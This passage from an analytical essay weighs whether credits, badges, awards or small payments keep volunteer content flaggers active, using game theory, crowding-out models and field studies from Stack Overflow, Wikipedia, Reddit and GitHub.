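The probability that nobody flags is (1 − q)^n, which equals (c/h)^(n/(n−1)). The table gives the results when the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

| Witnesses | Probability that each flags | Expected number of flags | Probability that nobody flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
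| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | 10.0% |

A comment that a thousand people see is thus ten times as likely to go unreported as one that two people see. The extra witnesses don't make anyone better off either, since each still expects h − c, the same as she would get by always flagging. Diekmann connects the game to what the psychologists Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders are less likely to help when others could. A lone witness, such as the user in a private conversation with a chatbot, has nobody else to rely on, so she flags whenever h exceeds c.

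Real groups often do better than the theory predicts. *Let George Do It*, which treats Olson's and Diekmann's ideas together, notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome the problem. Players in laboratory versions of the game also volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. One reason may be that the equilibrium treats all witnesses as identical. The game has other equilibria in which one particular witness always flags and the rest never do, and a standing moderator could easily fill that role. This arrangement fails when the moderator quits, particularly if the others don't notice that she has gone.

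Credits reduce the cost of flagging. If c is 3, h is 30, and each flag earns credits worth 2, the net cost is 1, and a hundred witnesses leave 3.2% of harmful comments unflagged. If inflation makes the credits worthless, that share rises to 9.8%. This is three times as high, but far from the complete stop that Ji predicts. Losing reviewers also makes little difference here. With 50 witnesses instead of 100, each flags twice as often, so the share of unflagged comments hardly changes.

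All this holds only if h is greater than c, which is doubtful for casual flaggers. A user who has already read a scam gains nothing from its removal unless she might see it again or cares about other readers. If h is less than c and there is no warm glow, nobody flags without credits, and Ji is right.

### How a reward can reduce flagging

Crowding out is the possibility that a reward damages a person's other motives, rather than adding to them as the theories so far assume. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood, and the economist Bruno Frey later surveyed many cases of this kind. Frey and Reto Jegen suggested that a person who cares about an activity loses the chance to show that she cares once somebody offers her a reward.

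Bénabou and Tirole turned this idea into a mathematical model. A person contributes up to the point where

marginal cost = v + m × y + reputational return

Here v is her own motivation, m is how much she values the reward, and y is the reward per contribution. The reputational return is how much contributing improves other people's opinion of her. They can see what she does and what she gets for it, but they must guess v and m. Without a reward, only somebody who cares would flag often. When there is a reward, she may just want the points, so flagging becomes weaker evidence of good character and its reputational return falls.

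The same reasoning applies even when nobody is watching the reviewer. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people remember what they did better than why they did it, and later judge themselves by their actions. A reviewer who earned points for flagging can therefore be less sure that she is public-spirited than if she had flagged without a reward. So confidential credits, like those on the sites Ji describes, protect her reputation but not necessarily her self-image.

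In the simplest case, people's own motivation is unrelated to how much they value the reward. Observers then give good character a weight of

ρ = 1 / (1 + θ² × y²)

when they interpret a contribution. θ is large if people differ much more in how they value the reward than in their own motivation. Suppose that θ is 1, that v averages 4 and m averages 1, and that a concern for image adds 5ρ flags a week. If marginal cost equals the number of flags, the average reviewer sends 4 + y + 5ρ.

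| Reward per flag (y) | Flags from own motivation and reward | Flags from concern for image | Total flags per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.2 | 9.2 |

With a reward of 2, each reviewer submits two fewer flags a week than with no reward, and the reward must reach almost 5 before it increases flagging. If reviewers cared nothing for their image, the last term would vanish and every increase in the reward would produce more flags. Bénabou and Tirole's full model also includes a wish not to look greedy, which can make even a tiny reward harmful. The theory predicts that modest rewards reduce effort when people care a good deal about their image, and that rewards increase effort when they are large or image matters little. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which payment reduced contributions, but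 also much evidence from workplaces that incentives work.

Credits should do less damage than cash. If nearly everyone places a similar, small value on points, θ is low and observers have little reason to suspect greed. Bénabou and Tirole use this argument to explain why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas. These gifts are cheap, few people want them badly, and the logo advertises the donor's generosity. A public badge for flagging has much the same qualities.

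Publicity has limits because observers may suspect that a reviewer with many badges is flagging to collect them. In the model, when actions are already highly visible and people differ in how much they care about their image, the benefit of publicity grows only with the cube root of visibility. A site would then have to make flagging eight times as visible to double that benefit.

Ji's formula contains no such cost, so a larger r always makes flagging more attractive and a fall in u always makes it less attractive. Crowding-out theory predicts the same when rewards are large or reviewers don't care what flagging reveals about them, but at modest rewards it can predict the reverse. If inflation reduced the reward in the table from 2 to 0, and everybody knew it, flagging would rise from 7 a week to 9.

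### The block of Chinese Wikipedia

Free riding implies that people contribute more when the group shrinks. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) tested this on Chinese Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors provide a public good. In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked access from the mainland. Editors elsewhere could still contribute, but they had suddenly lost many of their readers and fellow editors. The government's decision had nothing to do with how much those editors wanted to write, so it served as a natural experiment.

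Zhang and Zhu compared the remaining editors' contributions before and after the block. On average, they fell by 42.8%.

Editing might slow every autumn, so Zhang and Zhu repeated the comparison in a web appendix for 2003 and 2004, using the four weeks before October 19 and the four after October 31. The block might also have reduced editing on controversial topics simply by removing one side of an argument, so they checked for this, in part by looking separately at new articles. Their 2007 working paper, *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute*, reports that the robustness checks appear to support their explanation that editors value an audience. They also found that editors who cared more about social recognition cut their contributions more.

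This is a serious problem for the simple public-goods model. In the example with 10 free hours per user, halving a group of 100 should almost double each remaining member's contribution. Even the version with warm glow predicts a rise of about 8%. Some editors may have felt more responsible after the block, but a stronger effect outweighed that. The warm glow of writing an article seems to depend on how many people will read it or notice who wrote it.

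The block removed readers and collaborators together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Wikipedia's editors correct and extend each other's articles, so those who remained may have had less to respond to. The 42.8% is also a fall in activity and doesn't show how many editors quit.

Flaggers may react less strongly than Wikipedia editors when their audience shrinks. Every Wikipedia article has a public history of who changed what, but other users seldom know who flagged a comment. A flagger therefore has little recognition to lose, though she may still care how many readers she protects.

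If a volunteer cares about protecting readers, a site's growth gives her more reason to flag, the opposite of what Ji predicts. In Ji's model, new users bring new credits, which make existing ones less valuable. But new users are also more people to protect. Suppose that b, the benefit she gets from protecting readers with a flag, is proportional to the number of readers and equals 2 on a site with 500,000 of them, while a flag costs her 3. At that size, she needs credits to make up the difference. Once the site passes 750,000 readers, b alone covers the cost, and she would keep flagging even if inflation had made her credits worthless.

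## Experiments that gave volunteers praise, points or money

In theory, a modest reward could make volunteers do more or less. Several experiments have tested this by rewarding volunteers chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. Most of these volunteers wrote answers, articles or posts, so the results apply to flaggers only by analogy.

### One upvote on Stack Overflow

*Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2024) describes the largest experiment, which involved 12,182 Stack Overflow users. Readers can upvote an answer they find helpful, which earns its author 10 points of reputation. Every day from August 2023 to January 2024, Jiang looked for reasonably good answers that were three days old and gave about half of their authors, chosen at random, one anonymous upvote. The median participant had posted four answers and had 51 points, so 10 more was a noticeable gain.

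Over the next three weeks, about 30% of those who had received the upvote posted another answer, compared with about 26% of the control group, a relative increase of roughly 16%. The new answers were about as long and as well received in both groups.

The gap was still there four months later, but Jiang counted everyone who had answered at least once since the start, so it could persist after the upvote stopped motivating people. The gap opened in three weeks and then stayed the same size, which shows that the upvote produced additional answers rather than hurrying people who would have answered later anyway. The gap in the number of answers also stopped widening after about three weeks, whereas it should have kept growing if the recipients had still been more active in the fourth month.

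Jiang did not measure flagging, but did measure a similar behavior, downvoting, which marks a post as unhelpful and takes a little reputation from the voter. The upvote raised the share of users who downvoted anything within three weeks by 1.1 percentage points from 5.5%, an increase of a fifth. Downvotes earn no points, so rewarding one kind of work may have encouraged another, unrewarded kind. There are also simpler explanations. Users who got the upvote visited the site on slightly more days, and the extra points may have given some of them the minimum reputation required to vote.

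Ji would expect the same 10 points to matter less to people who already have many. The upvote increased the share who answered again by 23% among users with five to ten past answers, but by only 9% among those with more than ten. Jiang attributes this to experienced users already knowing how readers receive their answers, so they learn little from one more upvote. If so, the effect should have been largest among users with only one or two past answers, but it was 16% in that group.

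Jiang also checked whether users had had enough of points. Some had above-average reputation but had earned most of it in ways other than answering questions, such as by asking them. If these users were tired of points, the upvote should have affected them less than it affected users with little reputation, most of it from answers. It affected them at least as much. But half of all participants had no more than 51 points, so "above average" here can mean as few as five or six upvotes, and the test doesn't show how veterans with thousands of points would respond.

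### Points or privileges

Reputation on Stack Overflow also unlocks privileges at fixed thresholds, including 75 and 100 points. The upvote increased answering by 17% among users it carried over a threshold and by 21% among those it brought within 10 points of one, a difference that could easily be chance. If users only wanted privileges, the gap should have been larger. A user who goes from 70 to 80 points passes one threshold and is still 20 points short of the next, so she has less reason to write another answer than before, while a user who goes from 87 to 97 has more.

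To compare the two motives, Jiang fitted a model in which a user's utility is

U = γ × R + φ × q(R)

R is her reputation, q(R) is the number of privileges it unlocks, and γ and φ are how much she values each. She posts another answer if she expects the gain to outweigh the effort, apart from some random variation. Jiang then simulated removing each motive in turn. The share of users who answered fell to 26% of its normal level with γ set to zero, but only to 84% with φ set to zero. Jiang calls γ social motivation and concludes that it matters much more than privileges.

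This conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines social motivation, which covers everything that rises steadily with reputation, including status, altruism, warm glow and a simple liking for points. This definition mixes credits with non-credit benefits, so the fall to 26% doesn't show that people would carry on without credits. Ji could even cite the fall as evidence that they wouldn't. The formula also makes the thousandth point worth as much as the tenth, so it rules out by assumption the diminishing value that Ji's argument depends on.

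The two percentages are also less reliable than they look. Under Jiang's formula, a user who cared about neither points nor privileges would still answer about 5.5% of the time because of the random variation. That is a fifth of the control group's rate, so most of the 26% has nothing to do with privileges. The estimate of φ is very imprecise because the average of its logarithm is −19.6 with a standard error of 10, which is consistent with values that differ by many orders of magnitude.

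In another of Jiang's simulations, halving the probability of upvotes reduced the share of people who answered by about 8% at first, and by more once they had adjusted their expectations. Each further cut reduced participation more than the last. If real users behave this way, a site could cut its rewards considerably before it lost many contributors, but it would lose them faster as the rewards approached zero.

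### Awards for Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia's awards offer only recognition, whereas Jiang's upvotes also came with points. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether such awards keep newcomers from leaving. She and a group of experienced editors created an award called "Edelweiss with Star" on the German-language Wikipedia. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she removed vandals and advertisers from the list of new editors and picked 150 of the rest at random. The recipients got a small picture and a message on their personal discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list.

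In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 winners made at least one edit of any kind, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers in the control group. Some of those edits were thank-you notes, but the difference was still five percentage points after excluding edits to the award's page and editors' personal pages. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% of winners and 32% of the control group. Unlike Jiang, Gallus measured activity separately in each later period, so her figures show how many people were still contributing.

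| Three-month period after the award | Active winners | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52% | 47% |
| 2nd | 34% | 31% |
| 3rd | 27% | 24% |
| 4th | 26% | 23% |
| 5th | 21% | 20% |

The difference in the fifth period could be due to chance. In both groups, most newcomers had become inactive within a year, and the award only slightly increased the share who stayed. It also led some winners to take on less glamorous work. In the first month, 19% of winners joined discussions about articles, rules and other coordination, compared with 13% of the control group.

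Newcomers didn't have to do anything further to get the award, and most had probably never heard of it, so it can't have worked as Ji's credits do, by rewarding the next contribution. Winners could later receive higher grades of the award, which may have given a few of them a goal and makes the later figures harder to interpret. Gallus thinks recognition and a sense of belonging explain much of the effect, but the experiment didn't separate them from a wish for status. She is also careful not to claim too much from one surprising result, and calculates that a reader who had given the idea a 10% chance of being true should now give it about 69%.

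Gallus warns that awards must stay rare to keep their value, a concern close to Ji's credit inflation. The message to winners mentioned that more than 4,000 newcomers had been possible candidates. But Gallus never varied the number of awards, so the warning is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

For an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt selected 200 people from the most productive 1% of active editors on the English-language Wikipedia. None had ever received a barnstar, a badge that editors award one another. The researchers gave barnstars to half of the group and followed everybody for 90 days. Median productivity was 60% higher among the recipients. Five recipients made no edits in that time, compared with 14 people in the control group.

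Ninety days without editing is a better sign that someone has quit than a week without editing, but the two groups differed by only nine people on this measure. Other editors later gave barnstars to twelve of the recipients and only two people in the control group. Part of the effect may therefore have come from these later awards, which the first barnstar seems to have prompted.

In a 2014 follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt extended the experiment to slightly less active editors, those between the 91st and 99th percentiles. Awards did not raise these editors' productivity, and those who received one were more likely to stop editing than those who didn't. Productivity rose only in the top 1%. That group again had 200 members, of whom 19 stopped editing, so it is probably the original sample rather than a second test.

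This is hard to reconcile with Gallus's results, since her newcomers had done far less work and an award made them more likely to stay. However, her award came from a named committee of respected editors, while a barnstar comes from a single user. Gallus also mentions evidence that people who learn they have done more than average may decide they have done enough. That could apply more to a fairly active editor who gets a badge than to a beginner who is told that her first attempts were welcome, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

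### Awards on Reddit

Reddit users could once buy an award called Gold for someone else's post. For *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), Burtch, He and colleagues spent two months anonymously giving Gold to randomly chosen posts by 905 users. The recipients then posted more often and at greater length, especially if they were new to the community, but their later posts resembled the ones that had received the award. An earlier summary of the experiment, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), calls recognition a double-edged sword for this reason. On a flagging site, volunteers praised for reporting spam could similarly look for more spam and overlook subtler harms.

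A newer experiment found no such increase. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 Reddit posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users. They gave most of these users an award worth $1, from an account that either looked human or was plainly a bot. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. A control group got nothing. None of the awards increased the number of contributions over the next 12 hours, and people who won the bot's lottery contributed less than the control group.

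The two results may not conflict. In Jiang's experiment, the effect of an upvote took about three weeks to reach its full size, so 12 hours may be too short to detect it. Oda and colleagues also had only about 270 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a difference as small as Jiang's. The harm from the lottery is uncertain too, because they made many comparisons and did not adjust for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Such harm would make sense, though, if part of an award's value is that it recognizes the recipient's work, which a lottery prize does not do.

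### Small payments

Gallus cites a 2000 paper by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini for the claim, consistent with crowding-out theory, that small sums often motivate volunteers less than no money. Two later studies of small payments found the opposite, at least while the payments continued.

*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 520 Americans discussed politics for four weeks in six private Reddit communities. In two of these, members could earn $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. The offer spread commenting more evenly among members, possibly because it persuaded some of the quiet ones to comment. But each condition had only two communities, so one lively argument could noticeably affect the results. The participants had also signed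 up for a study, so they may not have felt like volunteers whose goodwill a payment could spoil.

The other study is not randomized, but it is the closest in this section to flagging because its volunteers send in reports. In Chiang Mai, Thailand, volunteers used a phone app to report signs of disease in livestock. *A long-term negative effect of monetary incentives on the participatory surveillance* (Kewprasopsak, Singhapreecha and colleagues, 2022) compared 49 volunteers who received 400 baht (about $11.50) a month with 18 who had refused any money. The table gives the average number of monthly reports.

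| Period | Paid volunteers | Unpaid volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Last five months of payment | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| One month after payment ended | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Five months after | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| Ten months after | 6.5 | 14.1 |

The paid group reported more while the payments lasted, even though the amount did not depend on whether they reported. Ten months after the payments ended, the group's reports had fallen by 73%. Kewprasopsak and colleagues conclude that money had permanently displaced the volunteers' sense of duty. That is possible, but people who turn down money are probably more committed than most and would have kept reporting longer anyway. The project had also covered the paid group's phone and internet bills, so reporting probably became more expensive for them when that support ended.

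Neither study found that small payments reduced effort while people were receiving them. The Thai figures are more worrying for a site that plans to pay for reports briefly and then rely on unpaid ones.

### Experiments closer to flagging

Moderators often sort comments by whether they break the rules. Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website for crowdsourced science, do similar work when they classify images for researchers. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, invited 3,300 of them to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland. They randomly varied the invitation and project page, and offered no money or points. One version said that the volunteers' work would advance crowd science and machine learning, another said that it would save researchers from hiring student assistants, and a third included neither message.

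Only 197 people took part. Those who saw neither message classified the most images, more than twice as many as those who read about the student assistants. But they got every question about an image right 35% of the time, compared with 45% for the group that read about the assistants and 49% for the group that read about advancing science. Only the science group's improvement is statistically clear. After adjusting for accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found no significant difference in output between the groups. A site that counted raw flags could likewise conclude that a message had put volunteers off when it had made them more careful.

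Volunteers read the messages before deciding whether to take part, so the experiment can't show whether the messages changed people's effort or attracted different people. Either way, telling people the purpose of the work affected its quality without any reward.

Experiments on rewards for flaggers are hard to find. The closest is *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), in which Shim and Jhaver asked 2,936 Americans to flag inappropriate posts in a simulation. Each person used one of 54 randomly assigned versions of the reporting form. People who saw the site's guidelines found the process more transparent, and those who had a text box for their objections felt they had more say.

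These results are opinions about a form, which participants gave right after using it. Shim and Jhaver didn't vary rewards or what people learned about what happened to their flags. Many participants said they wanted to hear the outcome promptly, and the flaggers Zhang and colleagues interviewed also wanted clear feedback. A site could test whether such feedback keeps people flagging by sending it to a random half of its flaggers and counting how many in each half are still active six months later.

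### A test of shrinking rewards

None of these experiments compares a steady reward with a shrinking one. Jiang and the researchers who gave out awards each gave a single, unexpected reward, so their results show the effect of a little recognition but not what happens when a reviewer earns less for the tenth flag than for the first. A direct test of Ji's prediction would assign reviewers at random to a flat or a diminishing reward schedule and record who quits.

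Suppose one group earns 6 credits for every valid flag. The other is on the invented schedule from the first section, which falls from 10 credits to 2 over five flags, and earns 2 for every later flag. Both groups have 30 credits after five flags, so neither schedule is more generous up to that point. If a flag again takes effort equivalent to 5 credits, the effect of each schedule depends on what motivates the reviewer:

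| What she responds to | Flat schedule | Diminishing schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal reward only | Never stops | Stops after 3 flags |
| Average reward only | Never stops | Stops after 6 flags |
| Marginal reward plus satisfaction worth 4 credits per flag | Never stops | Never stops |

Real reviewers differ in effort and satisfaction, so their departures would be less regular, but if Ji's argument is right, more of them would quit on the diminishing schedule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in retention as large as Gallus's seven percentage points, from a similar starting level, the site would need about 750 reviewers in each group. It should compare everyone it assigned, including those who flag once and leave, because the schedules would affect who reaches a fifth flag. It would also have to follow reviewers for months to distinguish those who had quit from those who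 had paused.

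## What happens at ranks, caps and withdrawn rewards

Some existing platforms provide a rough version of this test. A user reaches a rank, wins the last badge in a series or loses a counter from her profile, and her next contribution earns less than the one before. If she contributes only for credits, we would expect her to stop then. But most records count contributions rather than departures, so a fall could mean that people slowed down, switched to other work or left for good.

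### Before and after a rank

In *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, Goes, Guo and Lin (2016) studied a large site where members earn points by answering one another's questions. Members use these points to move up through ranks, each harder to reach than the last. They contributed more as they approached a rank and significantly less once they reached it.

The *Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* estimates how far members' activity per period fell when they reached the first rank, mostly from 994 members and 99,895 observations. The models compare each member's activity with the same member's activity at other times, so differences between keen and casual members don't distort the result. The table's three columns show the estimates under different assumptions about the shape of the rise in activity before the rank and the trend afterward.

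| Measure of activity | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Questions attempted, by points already received | 0.89 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Questions attempted, by time (129 members) | 1.55 | 2.72 | 3.96 |

Every estimate shows a drop, but the estimates range from 0.2 to almost 4 questions, and the smallest could be due to chance. It is therefore much more certain that there was a drop than how large it was.

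The second row differs from the others because members often have points pending while they wait for askers to accept their answers. When Goes and colleagues left these points out of their count, members seemed to slow down before they reached the rank. They had probably counted the pending points themselves and worked out that they had already done enough. Someone who responds to the marginal reward rather than the average would behave this way. A volunteer with many flags awaiting a moderator's decision could likewise stop a little before reaching a cap.

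It is harder to tell whether members paused or quit. In the straight-line model of questions solved, activity rose again as members earned points beyond the first rank, about half as steeply as before it. Either pausing or quitting could produce this pattern. A member who quits soon after reaching the rank stays at the same number of points, so all her empty weeks count as time spent just past the rank. This makes activity there look low and activity at higher point totals look like a recovery. In the models that measured time instead of points, attempts kept falling after the rank, as they would if some members were gradually leaving.

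The effects were smaller at higher ranks. If members cared only about rank, they would have reacted more strongly there, because the next rank is even further away. The members who reached those ranks probably had other reasons to answer questions.

Cash thresholds can have a similar effect. On an aesthetic-medicine platform that paid users for reaching set numbers of posts, those who had reached a threshold became less likely to continue posting. Approval from other users made this drop-off less common, which suggests that a non-credit benefit can partly make up for a reward that has run out.

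### Badges for voting

Stack Overflow's voting badges reward a task closer to flagging, since voters judge other people's posts. The silver badge, Civic Duty, requires 300 votes, and the highest, a gold badge called Electorate, requires 600 votes on questions.

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, lined up users' records by the day they won each badge. Voting rose substantially in the days before users won the badge, then almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level. Most other activity stayed steady, so users briefly did more work in total.

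Their model explains why people might return to normal rather than leave. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, on and off the site, and is worse off when she moves away from it. She accepts some of that loss to win a badge, so she votes more than she would like until she wins it, then goes back to her preferred mix. If that mix includes some voting, she continues without a reward. In the terms used earlier, her non-credit benefit b is enough to make at least some votes worthwhile.

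But the graphs can't show whether anyone quit right after winning a badge, because Anderson and colleagues included only users who were active for at least 60 days before and after winning it.

The rise before the badge also comes partly from how the records are lined up. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites*, proved that lining up records by the day of the badge creates a bump even if nobody cares about badges. If users vote 20 times on one day in ten, chosen at random, and not at all on the other nine, they average two votes a day. But they can only win the badge on a day when they vote, so the graph shows 20 votes on that day. If their voting days cluster, the graph also shows more votes than average on the days on either side.

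To separate real responses from this illusion, Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model that let users differ in whether they responded to the badge at all. They applied it to voting records from 2017 to 2019, covering ten weeks on either side of the badge. Among 5,701 winners of Electorate, it identified four groups:

| Group | Share of winners | Voting around the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-steerers | 63.2% | No change |
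| Strong-and-steady | 19.8% | More votes per active day beforehand, then a lower rate |
| Strong steerers | 13.5% | A sharp rise beforehand, then close to zero |
| "Dropouts" | 3.5% | A low, steady rate beforehand, then fewer active days |

The last two groups are the best evidence for Ji in these records. Together they make up 17% of the winners, and their voting fell below its normal level, not just below the peak. Hoernle and colleagues suggest that some of them may have stopped contributing altogether. Ten weeks is too short to be sure, and the graphs show only the votes the badge rewards, so a user who went back to answering questions would look the same as one who left the site.

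The model also allowed only downward changes after the badge, so it was bound to show some decline among users who responded, though not necessarily such a steep one. A version that allowed some users to return to their normal rate did not fit the data better overall.

Almost two-thirds of the winners showed no visible change after they ran out of voting badges to earn. This seriously weakens the claim that every rational reviewer will quit, but the winners are an unusual group because they had all voted on at least 600 questions. People who needed a badge to stay interested may have given up long before that. In a survey of 70 active users, only 24% chose badges as a motivation.

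### Badges for editing

Stack Overflow users who edit other people's posts earn a silver badge after 80 edits and a gold one after 500. In *One size does not fit all*, Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2021) followed 14,276 silver winners in records from 2008 to 2019. Most of those who never won gold edited little after winning silver. The 2,687 who won gold generally edited more between the two badges than before silver, and most slowed down markedly after gold.

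The contrast after the silver badge is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who later won gold must have made another 420 edits. A similar problem affects Yanovsky and colleagues' finding that the most active editors kept up a high rate for weeks after winning silver, since the researchers identified this group partly by how much its members edited. The slowdown after gold is more informative because the series of badges had ended and the group's definition didn't require its members to slow down.

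Even so, editors did a great deal of work after they had no further badge to earn. Yanovsky and colleagues counted 2,676 users with gold badges for both voting and editing. These users had made about 3.7 million edits, or 43% of all edits on the site, which is nearly 1,400 each on average. If the gold badge counts every edit, they needed only about 1.3 million edits to win their editing badges and made the other 2.4 million afterwards. A few very busy editors may account for many of these. For a site that needs a certain amount of work done, though, keeping such people matters more than the slowdown among most winners.

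### When corrections stop earning points

Ji's model gives a credit for every valid flag. Stack Overflow's editing rules are closer to this than badges, which are occasional prizes. Users with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest edits, and they earn 2 points for each accepted suggestion. At 2,000 points, their edits take effect immediately and no longer earn points. This is a reward cap for users who edit only to collect points.

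Hoernle and colleagues found that average editing fell to near zero after users passed 2,000 points, when edits stop earning points. Editing did not fall this way at 1,000 points, when edits still earn points. The researchers consider the loss of points a plausible reason for the fall. If they are right, this is the clearest case of a cap ending a kind of reviewing.

Another possible explanation is that the data include only suggested edits. The count would then fall to zero automatically, because users who can edit directly don't need to make suggestions. Editing also appeared consistently low among users around 20,000 and 25,000 points, as it would if direct edits were missing. The gold-badge winners' 1,400 edits each are also hard to reconcile with a near-total stop. Even a user who earned all her points by editing would reach 2,000 points after about 1,000 accepted suggestions, and most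 users would get there with fewer because they also earn points from questions and answers.

Bregolin (2020), in *Authority and Delegation in Online Communities*, found the opposite on a smaller site in the same network, for questions about learning English. Users made more edits just after they gained the right to edit without approval, and the increase lasted. Their commenting, which the new right did not affect, showed no matching change. Bregolin concludes that people value authority over content, and estimates that they are more willing to edit once they have it. But users also no longer had to wait for approval, so they may have edited more because each edit was less trouble.

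The site later raised the number of points required for this right, and some users lost it. Those who had anticipated the change stopped editing, even though their suggested edits could earn points again under the network's rules. They answered as many questions as before, so a platform that tracked only edits would have wrongly counted them as having left.

The result suggests that trust can replace points as a reward for some volunteers. It also shows that a site can easily drive them away by withdrawing that trust. The two effects differ in how widely they apply, because the new right mainly affected users who revealed little about themselves in their profiles. Users who listed outside links, such as a LinkedIn page, responded more slowly.

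### A small payment for reviews

The rewards discussed so far ran out. In Ji's model, introducing a reward should have the opposite effect and never reduce contributions. *Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution* (Sun, Dong and McIntyre, 2016) examines a case in which contributions fell anyway. A Beijing website let people find and review leisure services such as dance schools and ceramic studios. In January 2010, because reviews were declining, it began paying members about $0.25 per review, in credit they could spend at the listed businesses.

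The data cover 878 active members. The frequency of reviews fell by 43.8%, from 0.080 to 0.045, between the four weeks before the payment and the four weeks after. The effect depended on how many friends a member had on the site. These friends automatically received everything she reviewed. Members with few friends wrote 1,400% more reviews, while those with many wrote 90% fewer.

The first of these percentages describes growth from a very low base. The 689 members with no friends made up 78% of the sample, and the overall review frequency afterward was only 0.045. If their reviews increased fifteenfold, their frequency beforehand can't have been more than about 0.004, a twentieth of the average. The site gained a few reviews from people who had written almost none, but lost most of the reviews from its best contributors.

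This pattern fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that a small reward makes good deeds look less generous, which matters most to people with an audience. The study had no control group, and reviews were already declining, so the payment may not have caused the whole fall. But in the week the payment began, reviews by the two groups changed abruptly in opposite directions, which a general decline can't easily explain.

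The well-connected members stopped writing reviews, the only activity the site rewarded, but they did not leave. Their discussions increased slightly, and their logins and orders showed no change comparable to the one in reviews. The comparison was too short to show whether they would have started reviewing again, and the site later closed.

Two research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study also rated the quality of the reviews from 1 to 7. After the payment began, their average rating for effort fell from 4.82 to 4.46 among reviewers without friends and hardly changed among those with friends. The site paid for every review regardless of quality, whereas a flagging site that paid only for valid flags would at least discourage careless ones.

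Another finding gives no sign that reviewers lose interest as their contributions add up, as Ji suggests they do. The more reviews a member had already written, the more likely she was to write another. As with quit rates, though, this could simply mean that people who like writing reviews had written more of them.

### Rewards taken away

When a site cancels a reward, contributions should return to their pre-reward level if the reward only added to people's other motives, and fall below that level if it crowded them out.

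*Time to Stop?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of introducing and canceling payments for the quantity of contributions on a corporate platform. Introducing the payments increased participation without affecting quality. Canceling them lowered quality and reduced participation by more than introducing them had raised it, leaving participation lower than if the company had never paid.

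This is consistent with the fall in reports from the Thai livestock volunteers after their payments ended. But workers on a corporate platform may see a canceled payment as a pay cut, which could annoy them more than losing points would annoy a volunteer. We also can't tell from a net fall in participation whether some people stopped entirely or everybody did a little less.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and work together on code, withdrew a reward that involved no money. Each profile used to show how many days in a row its owner had contributed, and the count returned to zero after a missed day. In May 2016 GitHub removed these streak counters without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) studied the removal as a natural experiment in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, using records from 433,138 developers.

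Many developers abandoned long streaks after the change. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Moldon and colleagues found no immediate change among developers whose streaks were already longer than 200 days, perhaps because daily work had become a habit.

A programmer can lose a streak without quitting. If she starts taking Sundays off, she never reaches a seven-day streak again, but she may do just as much work. In the year after the change, weekend contributions in the sample rose from 45.3 million to 48.6 million, while their share of all contributions fell slightly, from 21.88% to 21.79%, so the total must have grown. Some of that growth came from developers who had joined recently, so it doesn't prove that everyone stayed, but there is no sign of a mass departure.

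Some of the lost activity may have had little value. During streaks of 60 days or more, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Moldon and colleagues suspect that many of these contributions served mainly to keep the counter going. If a flagging site rewarded daily activity, volunteers could likewise send one easy spam report a day to keep earning the reward. If the site removed the reward, the number of flags might fall without much harm to readers.

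Moldon and colleagues also followed more than 1,600 developers who had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks when the counters disappeared. Many of those who still reached day 100 stopped before day 105, although GitHub offered no prize for day 100. People can evidently stop at a goal they have set themselves, so a cluster of departures at a round number is weak evidence that a reward cap caused them, unless the cluster moves when the site moves the cap.

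### Credits for flagging itself

Very little is documented about schemes that gave credits specifically for flags. Ji has almost no data on Tencent's and Bilibili's schemes. YouTube Heroes also rewarded other work, so the total number of people who left it would not show whether flaggers had lost interest in their points. Figures on how long volunteers stayed are hard to find, as are detailed explanations from the companies.

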